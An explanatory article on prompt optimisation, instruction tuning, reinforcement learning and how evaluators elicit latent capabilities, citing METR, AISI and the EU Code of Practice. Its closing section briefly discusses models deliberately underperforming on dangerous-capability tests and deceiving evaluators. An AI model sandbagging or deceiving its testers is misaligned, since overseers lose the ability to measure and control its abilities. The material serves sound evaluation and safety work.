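Here the sum runs over D, a set of known facts about one relation. For each fact, s is the subject, o is the correct answer, and t(s) is the prompt with the subject filled in. In BERT, the main model tested, with 110 million parameters, each vector has 768 numbers, so a prompt with five vectors has 3,840 adjustable numbers for each relation. OptiPrompt's best version raised BERT's accuracy on LAMA from 42.2% with AutoPrompt to 48.6%.

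AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt need access to the model's internals, so GPT-3 users could not apply them through OpenAI's API. Their results still show what can happen when someone searches hard for a prompt.

### Recalling facts from an untrained model

Zhong and colleagues asked whether the 6.4-point gain over AutoPrompt came from facts stored in BERT or from information the prompts had picked up from the facts used to tune them. None of the tuning facts appeared in the test, and learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help predict where John Donne was born.

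But the tuning facts contained patterns that helped predict answers. In the data, 60% of the answers about native languages were French, and 72% of the answers about continents were Antarctica. Subjects' names also helped. For example, a subject with "football" in its name was likely to be a member of FIFA. A simple statistical classifier that learned only from the tuning facts, with no language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right.

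To test whether prompts could exploit these patterns, the researchers optimised prompts for a copy of BERT with random parameters. This copy had not been trained on any text, so every correct answer had to come from tuning the prompt. AutoPrompt produced no correct answers, while OptiPrompt answered 19.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 50.8% with the trained model. Nearly all the untrained model's correct answers were the most common answer for a relation.

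Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 doesn't measure BERT's knowledge, because BERT may know some facts that an untrained model can also guess. Prompts may also exploit the patterns better in a trained model, and AutoPrompt is evidence that they do. It scored zero on the untrained model, but for six relations it found prompts that made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts made BERT answer "bishop" whenever it had to name the position a person held.

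The researchers therefore split the test into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the simple classifier could predict it, or if a version of BERT could do so after they had reset some or all of its parameters to random values and fine-tuned it on the tuning facts. The table gives the trained BERT's accuracy in per cent.

| Facts | Hand-written prompts | Mined and paraphrased prompts | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
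|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt improved on hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its apparent gain in knowledge is doubtful. OptiPrompt gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that hand-written prompts had failed to retrieve facts stored in BERT. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the hard facts may contain patterns that the three tests of easiness did not detect.

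Prompts that people can read have the same weakness on a smaller scale. When a hand-written prompt ended "has the position of ____", BERT answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' search had found a version with a seemingly insignificant "a" before the blank, which raised the figure to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer 27.3% of the time.

A survey of this research, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), gives two possible reasons why optimised prompts do better. They may resemble the model's training text more closely, or they may fit the distribution of facts in the test. In the first case the prompt draws out knowledge the model already had, but in the second it partly supplies the answers, so a higher score alone doesn't show which happened.

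### Instructions written by language models

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, had language models write prompts in ordinary English. In their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer, they showed a model a few inputs with the right outputs and asked it what the instruction was. They tested the suggestions, usually 50 of them, on labelled examples and kept the best. On 24 fairly simple language tasks, the chosen instructions did as well as human-written ones or better.

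They also tried to improve on "Let's think step by step", the phrase that had raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on MultiArith's word problems to 78.7%. They collected solutions that the model had written after that phrase and discarded those with wrong answers. They then searched for a phrase beginning with "Let's" that made the model most likely to write the remaining solutions. The best phrase they found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and ended by giving the reason, which was to make sure the answer was right. It raised accuracy to 82.0% on MultiArith, and from 40.7% to 43.0% on the harder problems in GSM8K.

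These small gains may be partly due to selection, because the search covered the same group of tasks as the tests. But the phrase can hardly contain the solutions, since it is a single sentence, identical for every problem, with no numbers or arithmetic. The model still had to work out each answer, so its success is much stronger evidence of ability than success with a prompt tuned separately for each kind of fact.

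A search can also find a prompt that scores well without doing what the tester wanted. Zhou and colleagues searched for instructions that would make a model's answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods. Some of the best-scoring instructions led the model to give answers such as "No comment", which are truthful but useless.

More recent optimisers can produce much longer instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs a model on a few tasks, then passes the full record, including error messages, to a second language model call, which identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It keeps prompts that are the best on at least one task, even if their average score is low, because they may contain an idea that later prompts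 can build on.

Across six tests, GEPA raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0% to 65.2%. On AIME-2025, a mathematics competition, the score rose from 49.3% to 59.3%, but the test has only 30 problems, so that is about three more correct answers. With Qwen3 8B, a smaller open model, GEPA averaged 54.9%, compared with 48.9% for a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's parameters. However, reinforcement learning did better than GEPA on AIME-2025.

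GEPA's prompts contain advice about the task. In one test, the model had to write a second search query after reading a summary of the first query's results. The original prompt was a single line naming the inputs and the output. The optimised prompt contained instructions to look for what was still missing and to avoid repeating the question. It also contained an instruction to target the wider region if the question was about that region but the summary covered a small parish.

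Such a prompt is more like a short training manual than a clearer request. Its advice helped on test questions that were not used to write it. Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also helped a different model, raising GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. The model could evidently do better than its first score suggested, but it needed advice that GEPA had worked out from labelled examples. Whether to call that a latent capability depends on how much help the tester allows.

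In another experiment, the help clearly came from outside the model. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to optimise GPT-4o's prompts for writing programs for a type of AMD chip, deliberately using the same tasks for optimisation and scoring. When a program failed, the feedback could include relevant passages from technical manuals. The programs' average use of the chip's vector hardware was 30.5% with GEPA, compared with 4.3% when GPT-4o revised its programs without it. This is a good way to get faster programs, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o already knew how to write them.

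The same search can make a model look worse. The researchers rewarded GEPA for lower scores and found a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. The prompt still described the task correctly but included trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Most replies ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer.

### Checks on a claim of latent capability

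A tester who thinks a prompt has revealed a hidden ability should first try it on fresh questions. This removes most of the luck in picking the best of many prompts, but new questions can share patterns with the old ones, as the LAMA facts did. The tester should therefore also vary the mix of answers, for example by including fewer bishops, so that a prompt that relies on the most common answer will do worse.

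Success with a short, general prompt is better evidence of a model's ability than success with a long or narrowly tuned one, because a short, general prompt can supply less of the answer. Length is only a rough guide, since adding "a" was enough to change BERT's answers about bishops. A better check is to optimise a prompt in the same way for an untrained copy of the model. If the untrained copy also succeeds, the prompt or the test is supplying at least some of the answers. If the untrained copy fails, the claim that the trained model has the ability is stronger but not proven, because AutoPrompt failed on the untrained BERT and still exploited patterns in the trained one.

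GPT-3's users could not run that control, but they could have trained a simple classifier on the labelled examples they used to choose a prompt, as Zhong and colleagues did with the facts. If the classifier had scored as well as GPT-3, GPT-3's score would have been poor evidence of anything it had learned in training.

Testers should also report how hard they searched. Perez and colleagues recommend listing every prompt considered, explaining how the researchers chose between them, counting all the labelled examples that influenced any decision, and, if possible, running the final test only once. The amount of searching varies widely. *Dual-Phase Accelerated Prompt Optimization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that an optimiser called OPRO needs nearly 200 rounds of revision on some tasks. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA's budget ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 scored runs per test. Without such figures,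 a reader can't tell whether a high score came from the tester's first prompt or from the best of several hundred.

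## How far did instruction tuning replace hand-written prompts?

Instruction tuning replaced the part of a prompt that marked the text as a request. From 2022, users of OpenAI's default models could type a plain instruction without adding labels, an invented author or solved examples. The best prompt OpenAI's researchers had written for GPT-3 closed only about half of the gap between GPT-3 and the company's tuned model. Researchers still disagree about how much such training adds new abilities and how much it makes existing ones easier to bring out.

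### From a long prompt to training

By early 2021, some AI safety researchers saw GPT-3's dependence on prompts as a problem that training might solve. One example was health advice. GPT-3's training text contained a great deal about symptoms and remedies, perhaps enough for it to give better advice than a stranger on a web forum, but it tended to answer as such a stranger might. The researchers wanted to get the best advice the model could give, even when it had learned more medicine than the people training it. Nobody knew how much better that advice would be. GPT-3's medical knowledge might have been so mixed with folklore that no training could separate the two without an outside source of truth.

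Researchers at the AI company Anthropic started with a prompt, which Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. It consisted of 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote them without much planning. A base model replied as the assistant would when the conversations were placed before a user's message. GPT-3's context window could have held only about a third of this prompt, but Anthropic's models could process 8,192 tokens.

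The researchers tested base models with up to 52 billion parameters on about 200 pairs of replies, measuring whether each model assigned the better reply a higher probability. Adding a prompt of 14 example conversations raised the scores, and larger models gained more. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. This suggests that the models had already learned to imitate this kind of character, and that the conversations indicated which character to imitate.

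The prompt took up over half of the context window and required extra computation for every reply. It also made smaller models worse at writing code, although the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved. It did not remove the sensitivity to format described earlier. On LAMBADA, the layout of the question changed accuracy far more than the prompt did, and the prompt did not reduce the differences between layouts.

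Askell and colleagues then trained the prompt's effect into the model, a method they called context distillation:

1. Take a passage of ordinary text, X.
2. Put the prompt, C, before it and record the probabilities that the original model gives each next token.
3. Train a copy of the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt.

The training minimises:

L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

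Here p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's and is zero when they match.

Distillation differs from training the model on the prompt itself. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model predicts 64 next. Training the model on that list would make it treat such lists as common, but it would not predict 64 at the start of every new text. A distilled copy would predict 64 there, because it behaves as if it had just read the list.

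People who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so the distilled model kept most of the prompt's effect. This is a clear case of training that reveals an ability the model already had, because the distilled model was trained only to imitate the original model with a 4,600-word prompt.

Askell and colleagues did not expect prompts alone to produce an assistant that was honest about its own abilities, because few web pages contain an example of one. A base model imitates its training text, so it may imitate a helpful person who offers to book a flight, even though the model cannot book one.

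### Training on many tasks

Two groups published a more direct method in autumn 2021. Each took existing datasets, rewrote every example as an instruction with an answer, trained a base model on the mixture, and tested it on kinds of task left out of the training. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced a model called FLAN, and *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called T0.

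| | FLAN | T0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 137 billion | 11 billion |
| Training data | Up to 62 datasets, ten wordings each | 39 datasets, about eight wordings each |
| Kinds of task left out | One group at a time | Four throughout |
| Compared with zero-shot GPT-3 | Better on 20 of 25 datasets | As good or better on 9 of 11 |

In the last row, T0's result is stronger evidence than FLAN's. The FLAN researchers used labelled examples, where they could, to choose the best of the ten wordings for each dataset, so their figure overstates what a new user would get. The T0 researchers took the median over all their wordings, while the published GPT-3 scores probably came from wordings that OpenAI had tuned. T0 was also about 16 times smaller than GPT-3.

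FLAN and GPT-3 had different base models, so comparing FLAN with its own base model better isolates the effect of tuning. FLAN did better on most datasets, but on only three of seven tasks in which the model had to finish a sentence or passage. Wei and colleagues suggested that instructions are largely redundant for these tasks because a base model already continues text. T0 had a similar weakness. On HellaSwag, its median accuracy was 33.7% with an instruction in the prompt and 57.9% without one, so a badly chosen prompt could still lower a tuned model's accuracy by 24 points.

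The instructions mattered in training. The model did much worse on new tasks when Wei and colleagues trained it on the same inputs and answers without instructions. It also did worse when they replaced each instruction with the dataset's name. So besides practicing many tasks, the model had to learn to connect instructions with the tasks they describe.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues also tested whether training on varied wordings made the model less sensitive to wording. Their 36 contributors wrote prompts in different styles, including one in which a website administrator asks whether two questions are similar enough to merge. When they increased the number of wordings from one per dataset to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of 11 new datasets, and the spread of scores across wordings shrank on 7. Training on more datasets also raised the median but did not consistently reduce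 the spread.

For comparison, the full-size GPT-3 scored 58.8% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when given OpenAI's published wording. With nine other wordings, its median score was 53.0%, close to guessing. A user who wrote a natural question would probably have concluded that GPT-3 could not do the task.

Tuning did not help every model. FLAN's method made models with 68 and 137 billion parameters better at new tasks but made those with 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. T0's method, however, helped a model with only 3 billion parameters. Sanh, Webson and colleagues suggested their model's different original training and more varied prompts as reasons, but did not test which was responsible.

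### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

FLAN and T0 learned from research datasets, most of which have short answers that a program can grade. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the kind of requests that OpenAI's customers made. Their InstructGPT models started from GPT-3 and had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters.

They first had to find some instructions. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI asked its contractors to write the first ones. OpenAI trained an early model on the contractors' answers and released it for testing in January 2021, after which customers' own requests supplied most of the material. About 40 contractors worked on the project. The method had three steps:

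1. Contractors wrote good replies to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model wrote between four and nine replies to a prompt, and a contractor ranked them. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts.
3. The tuned model wrote replies to about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring replies more likely.

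A ranking of four replies gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. For each pair, the reward model learns by minimising:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the reply the contractor preferred, y_l is the other reply, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer y_w to y_l. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

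In the third step, the model could drift towards odd replies that the reward model happened to score highly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model produced in the first step:

r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

π_SFT is the probability that the first-step model gives the reply, π_RL is the probability under the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. If β were 0.1 and the model had become 20 times as likely to write a certain reply, the penalty would be 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3.

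Ranking answers is easier for contractors than writing them, because people can often recognise a better answer than they could write. But a contractor who can't tell good medical advice from convincing nonsense will still sometimes rank the nonsense higher, and the model will learn to write more of it.

### InstructGPT against a prompted GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues wanted a fair comparison with GPT-3, so they tried to find a good prompt for it. Two of them held a contest in which each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted their two best introductions to place before a user's instruction. The winning introduction was the one that earned GPT-3's replies the highest scores from the reward model.

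Contractors then compared replies to requests from customers whose data OpenAI had not used in training. They preferred the full-size InstructGPT's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time (±3 points) when GPT-3 had no introduction, and 71% of the time (±4 points) when the winning few-shot introduction came before GPT-3's instructions.

By a rough calculation, the introduction removed a little under half of the difference. On the reward model's scale, a preference of 85% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and 71% corresponds to 0.90. A longer search might have found a better introduction, since two people spent only an hour each, which is short by the standards of later prompt optimisers.

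The contest introduction also had to suit every request, whereas GPT-3's users wrote prompts for particular tasks. Most of the test requests came from people using early InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. InstructGPT's better performance on those prompts is the best evidence that tuning could replace hand-written prompts.

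Contractors also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. Ouyang and colleagues report that this held even when GPT-3 had the few-shot introduction. Contractors judged whether a reply was useful, and a small model's answer can be more useful than a larger model's fluent continuation that ignores the question, so the result doesn't mean that the small model knew more. On TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT model did slightly worse than an untuned GPT-3 of the same size.

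A separate group of judges, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors who had. This suggests that OpenAI had not simply trained the model to please those contractors. InstructGPT also made things up less often, a measure that depends less on taste. On tasks such as summarising, where a reply should contain only information from the source text, it did so in 21% of replies, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

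The choice of training tasks mattered too. When OpenAI trained separate copies of the full-size GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets, they did about as well as GPT-3 with the contest introduction. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions 78% and 79% of the time. About 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering, the tasks that research datasets mostly cover.

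InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including HellaSwag and French-to-English translation, the task that GPT-3's users had worked to write prompts for. OpenAI reduced these losses from tuning by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last step.

### Did tuning reveal abilities or add them?

When OpenAI made InstructGPT its default model in January 2022, it suggested in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out through prompt engineering alone. Its reason was that the procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training, and so could teach the model little that was new.

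The 2% figure is weaker support than it sounds, because 2% of GPT-3's original training is 6 billion tokens. That is about two-thirds of what Wikipedia supplied, and a model can learn more than a little from it. FLAN's figures support the argument better. Its tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 246 million tokens, which is about one for every 10,000 of the 2.49 trillion tokens in the base model's training collection.

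InstructGPT's behaviour on unfamiliar requests is better evidence. Over 96% of its tuning data was in English and very little involved code, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. According to Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3 could do these tasks too but needed more careful prompting. Tuning seems to have taught the model a general habit of following instructions, which it applied to skills it already had, since so few examples can hardly have taught it French or Python.

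For the 2023 paper *LIMA*, researchers led by Chunting Zhou tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies, without reinforcement learning. People judged the tuned model's replies to be as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The researchers proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in its original training, and that tuning teaches it which style and format to use with people.

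Lin and colleagues, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used prompts instead of tuning. They gave base models a short description of an assistant and a fixed set of as few as three example exchanges, and got replies that could rival those of tuned models. They also compared base models with their tuned versions token by token. At most positions the two ranked the same token first, and the differences were largely stylistic, such as how a reply opens or when it adds a warning.

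*In-Context Alignment* (2023) describes a related method that picks new examples for each request. It searches a collection of 9,716 prompts with replies to find the prompts most similar to the user's. It then puts up to 3,000 tokens of these examples before the request and gives the combined text to a base version of Meta's Llama 2. The method leaves the base model's parameters unchanged, but it still relies on another model's instruction tuning, because GPT-3.5-turbo, an instruction-tuned model, wrote all the replies in the collection.

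These results show that a base model can sound like an assistant with very little help. They are weaker evidence that tuning adds no ability, because a person comparing two fluent replies may miss factual errors. Changing only a few tokens can also change the answer substantially. Wang and Zhou found that a different first token can lead a model to work through a problem instead of guessing.

Other evidence suggests that tuning does more than replace a good prompt. Wei and colleagues optimised soft prompts, which are adjustable vectors used in place of words, for both FLAN and its base model on tasks unlike those in the tuning. FLAN did better in every setting, often by more than 10 points when 32 labelled examples were used. If its training had only shown the model which task to do, an optimised prompt should have done the same for the base model. The search may, however, have missed better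 prompts for the base model.

The arithmetic scores reported earlier raise a similar difficulty. With the same eight worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 solved more than twice as many MultiArith problems as GPT-3. The examples made the task equally clear to both models, so better recognition of the task is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the gap may come from parts of the later model's training other than instruction tuning.

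The answer also depends on what counts as an ability the model already has. The Codex paper counts any ability that a small amount of fine-tuning can bring out, which makes OpenAI's claim close to true by definition. A stricter definition counts only abilities that some readable prompt can bring out. Under that definition, the evidence supports the claim for style, following instructions and tasks that GPT-3 could do with careful prompting, but leaves it open for arithmetic and reasoning.

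### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

The argument returned in 2025 over models trained to reason. Developers have a model write many solutions to problems with checkable answers, usually in mathematics or programming. A program checks each solution, and reinforcement learning makes the successful ones more likely. This greatly raises the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, and the dispute is over whether it could already have solved them before training.

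Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The score for a test is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers generate n attempts, count the c that are correct, and use a formula from the Codex paper:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 2 correct solutions among 10, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

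Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs …?*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when the models had only a few attempts at each one. With more attempts, the base models caught up and often solved more. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

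An invented example shows how the lines can cross. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easier and harder problems. On each attempt, the base model has a 30% chance of solving an easier problem and a 2% chance of solving a harder one. Training raises the first chance to 90% but reduces the second to zero, because the model now always uses the method that suits the easier problems.

| Attempts allowed | Base model, % | Trained model, % |
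|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 45 |
| 10 | 58 | 50 |
| 100 | 93 | 50 |

The trained model is the better choice for someone who can ask only once. The base model is better if the user can check a hundred answers automatically, but without such a checker, having a correct answer somewhere among the hundred is of little use.

At high values of k, a model can also succeed by luck. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to hard problems to check that the reasoning was valid. Luck is also less of a concern in programming tests, because a random program almost never works.

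Within weeks, researchers at Nvidia replied with *ProRL* (2025), for which they had trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model succeeded on some of those tasks where the base model failed every time, no matter how many attempts it was given. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities if it runs for long enough.

Both findings can be right, since short and long training may have different effects. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model writes, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. But the model's skills improve during training, and its later attempts build on them. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It will complete all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. If training on simpler problems raises each step to 90%,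 the model will succeed in about 35% of attempts. Strictly, the base model could already produce the solution, but too rarely for the ability to be useful or for any feasible number of attempts to detect it.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) left the base model unchanged and improved how they sampled text from it. Their method raises the probability of each complete text to a power, which favours whole solutions to which the model assigns high probability. A low temperature instead sharpens the choice of each token separately.

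Suppose a model starts a wrong approach with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. The wrong approach has four equally likely endings, so each has a total probability of 0.15, while the right approach has only one ending, which keeps the full 0.4.

| Way of choosing | Chance of the right answer, % |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31 |
| Squaring the probability of each whole answer | 64 |

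Squaring the probability of each whole answer favours the right one, because no single wrong answer is as likely. Real problems have too many possible solutions to list, so Karan and Du's software repeatedly rewrites part of a draft and keeps or rejects each change based on the probabilities. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, base models' first answers with this method were nearly as good as those from models trained with reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The method needs no training or marked answers, but it uses much more computation for each answer.

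This is stronger evidence for latent ability than a high pass@k, because nobody picks out the correct answer afterwards. It applies only where the model gives good solutions a higher probability than any particular bad one, so it does not cover the tasks in *ProRL* that the base model never solved. The studies on both sides mainly used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they do not show how much of the best current models' ability comes from reinforcement learning.

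### What users still have to write

Prompts for GPT-3 did several jobs at once, and later training took over some of them.

| Job of the prompt | With current models |
|---|---|
| Showing that the text is a request | Instruction tuning does this |
| Suggesting a careful, competent author | Tuning mostly does this |
| Asking for intermediate steps | Reasoning models write them unasked |
| Showing an unusual format or style | An instruction may do, but examples help |
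| Supplying facts, purpose and standards | The user still does this |
| Getting round tokenisation | Still useful for some spelling and arithmetic |

Training can't fully replace the part of a prompt that specifies what a particular user wants. It can teach a model that "Summarise this report" calls for a summary, but not that the reader is a finance director who has seen last year's figures and wants one page. In 2020, Brown and colleagues thought a request for a table of world records was unfair, and that request still doesn't specify the columns. A tuned model will choose reasonable ones, but a user who wants others has to say so.

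Examples still helped somewhat after instruction tuning. Adding them to FLAN's prompts improved its results on every group of tasks, most of all on those with long or complicated outputs, and made the results vary less with the prompt's wording. Longer written advice can also help, as it did with GEPA, and most such advice would help a person do the task too.

Exact wording now matters less on average, but it can still determine a single answer, as Hua and colleagues found. Rephrasing the question can therefore help someone who needs to rely on one answer, although the replies can agree and still be wrong.

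## How do evaluators look for latent capability now?

Evaluators who test a model for dangerous abilities now treat its first score as a starting point. They rewrite prompts, add tools, allow repeated attempts and train the model further, then leave a margin for improvements they haven't found. These methods are called elicitation, and the elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under one method and its score under the best method known. Measured gaps range from a few points to most of the scale, depending on the task and on how poor the first attempt was.

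### Why a weak test can mislead a developer

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can help with cyberattacks. The developer's testers try a few prompts, get poor results and approve the release. Users then have months to look for better prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 would work, a tester who tries 30 at random has about a 3% chance of finding one. If 10,000 users try one each, at least one of them will almost certainly succeed, and that user can tell the others.

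METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave three reasons in its elicitation guidelines (2024) for not testing a model as it is. Someone may modify the model, for example after stealing it or because the developer has published its parameters. Even if nobody can modify it, many users will try different prompts and tools. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail particular tests while keeping most of the ability behind them, and active elicitation makes this harder to hide.

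GPT-3's users would have recognised the second reason. The first was less pressing in 2020 because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters.

Evaluators may also credit a model with an ability it doesn't have if they excuse too many of its failures. The developer may then restrict a model that was safe to release.

### How evaluators search for the best score

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators first give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools. They also give it a good harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory during a test and reads its answers. At a minimum, METR wants the model to be able to write out its reasoning, run commands on a computer and see the results, and manage tasks too long for its context window.

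The evaluators then study the remaining failures on a set of practice tasks and sort them into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on nearly all tasks | The harness cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it even in the final test, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a technical concept | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, then let it count |
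| Trade-off: a fix here may do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it in practice and let what remains count |

Many of GPT-3's failures would count as spurious. METR's examples include "laziness", in which a model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it. GPT-3's reply that it was too lazy to draw a picture of the dolls is similar.

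Evaluators keep the practice tasks separate from the final test, which guards against the lucky selection of prompts described earlier. If an agent scores much higher in practice than in the final test, the evaluators may have fitted their methods to the practice tasks. METR also lists signs of poor elicitation, such as failures on easy tasks or results that vary widely. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may be misreading it on some attempts.

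At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team later tries to find one. This makes a claim of inability more useful than "the model failed", because readers learn how hard the evaluators looked and other teams have a specific claim to disprove.

METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, which it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". In its collection of evaluation resources, METR also acknowledges that the method can overestimate capability if evaluators wrongly class failures as spurious, or underestimate it if they miss a fixable failure. Deciding which failures are spurious is the weak point, because evaluators have to judge how easily someone could fix them.

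The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and report methods that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Besides using prompts and tools, they may have several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says current methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, much as prompts and the order of examples did for GPT-3.

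Evaluators also vary how much effort they put into getting good outputs, to represent different attackers. A person with little technical skill may only type questions, while a well-funded group can build software to run the model, pay for many attempts and recognise a good answer. One model can therefore have several relevant scores for different kinds of attacker.

The number of attempts evaluators should allow a model depends on the threat. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post on good practice, recommends counting a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds, where this fits the threat. It fits coding, for example, because an attacker can run each program to see whether it works. Where an attacker couldn't recognise the right answer, it is fairer to have the model select one, for example its most common answer.

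The post also recommends giving outside evaluators at least a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't learned to refuse requests, and removing safeguards that act while the model is running. Otherwise, the model may score low only because it refused. Refusals are useful evidence about the safeguards, but they provide little evidence of what the model could do if someone bypassed them.

Evaluators then add a margin for what they have missed. METR (2024) includes one in an example protocol for testing whether models can act dangerously on their own. Suppose a developer has promised extra protections for any model that completes 50% of a set of tasks, and its evaluators get a new model to 42%. If earlier models gained about ten points from later improvements, the developer should plan for 52% and add the protections now. The margin's accuracy depends on the estimate of those later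 gains, which is one reason to measure elicitation gaps.

### What the EU's Code and developers' frameworks ask for

The European Union has turned some of this practice into official guidance. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was published on 10 July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies may show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later.

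Appendix 3.2 of the Code's safety and security chapter contains the elicitation requirement. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises it, companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation (failing to bring out what the model can do) and of deception by the model during the test. The methods must also match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. Examples include prompt engineering, tools, fine-tuning and changing how much computation the model may use in answering.

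Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, notes that the requirement covers strategic underperformance and that the Code also requires safety margins when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers obligations that its lead drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Signatories can use lighter tests during development that need not follow Appendix 3, but they must do a full assessment before they put a model on the market. They must also consider software that others may build around the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee it, so they can't assume that people will use the model only by typing questions into it.

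The "state of the art" standard changes as better methods appear, which suits the field but makes compliance hard to check. It also doesn't specify how many prompts to try or how long to spend on them.

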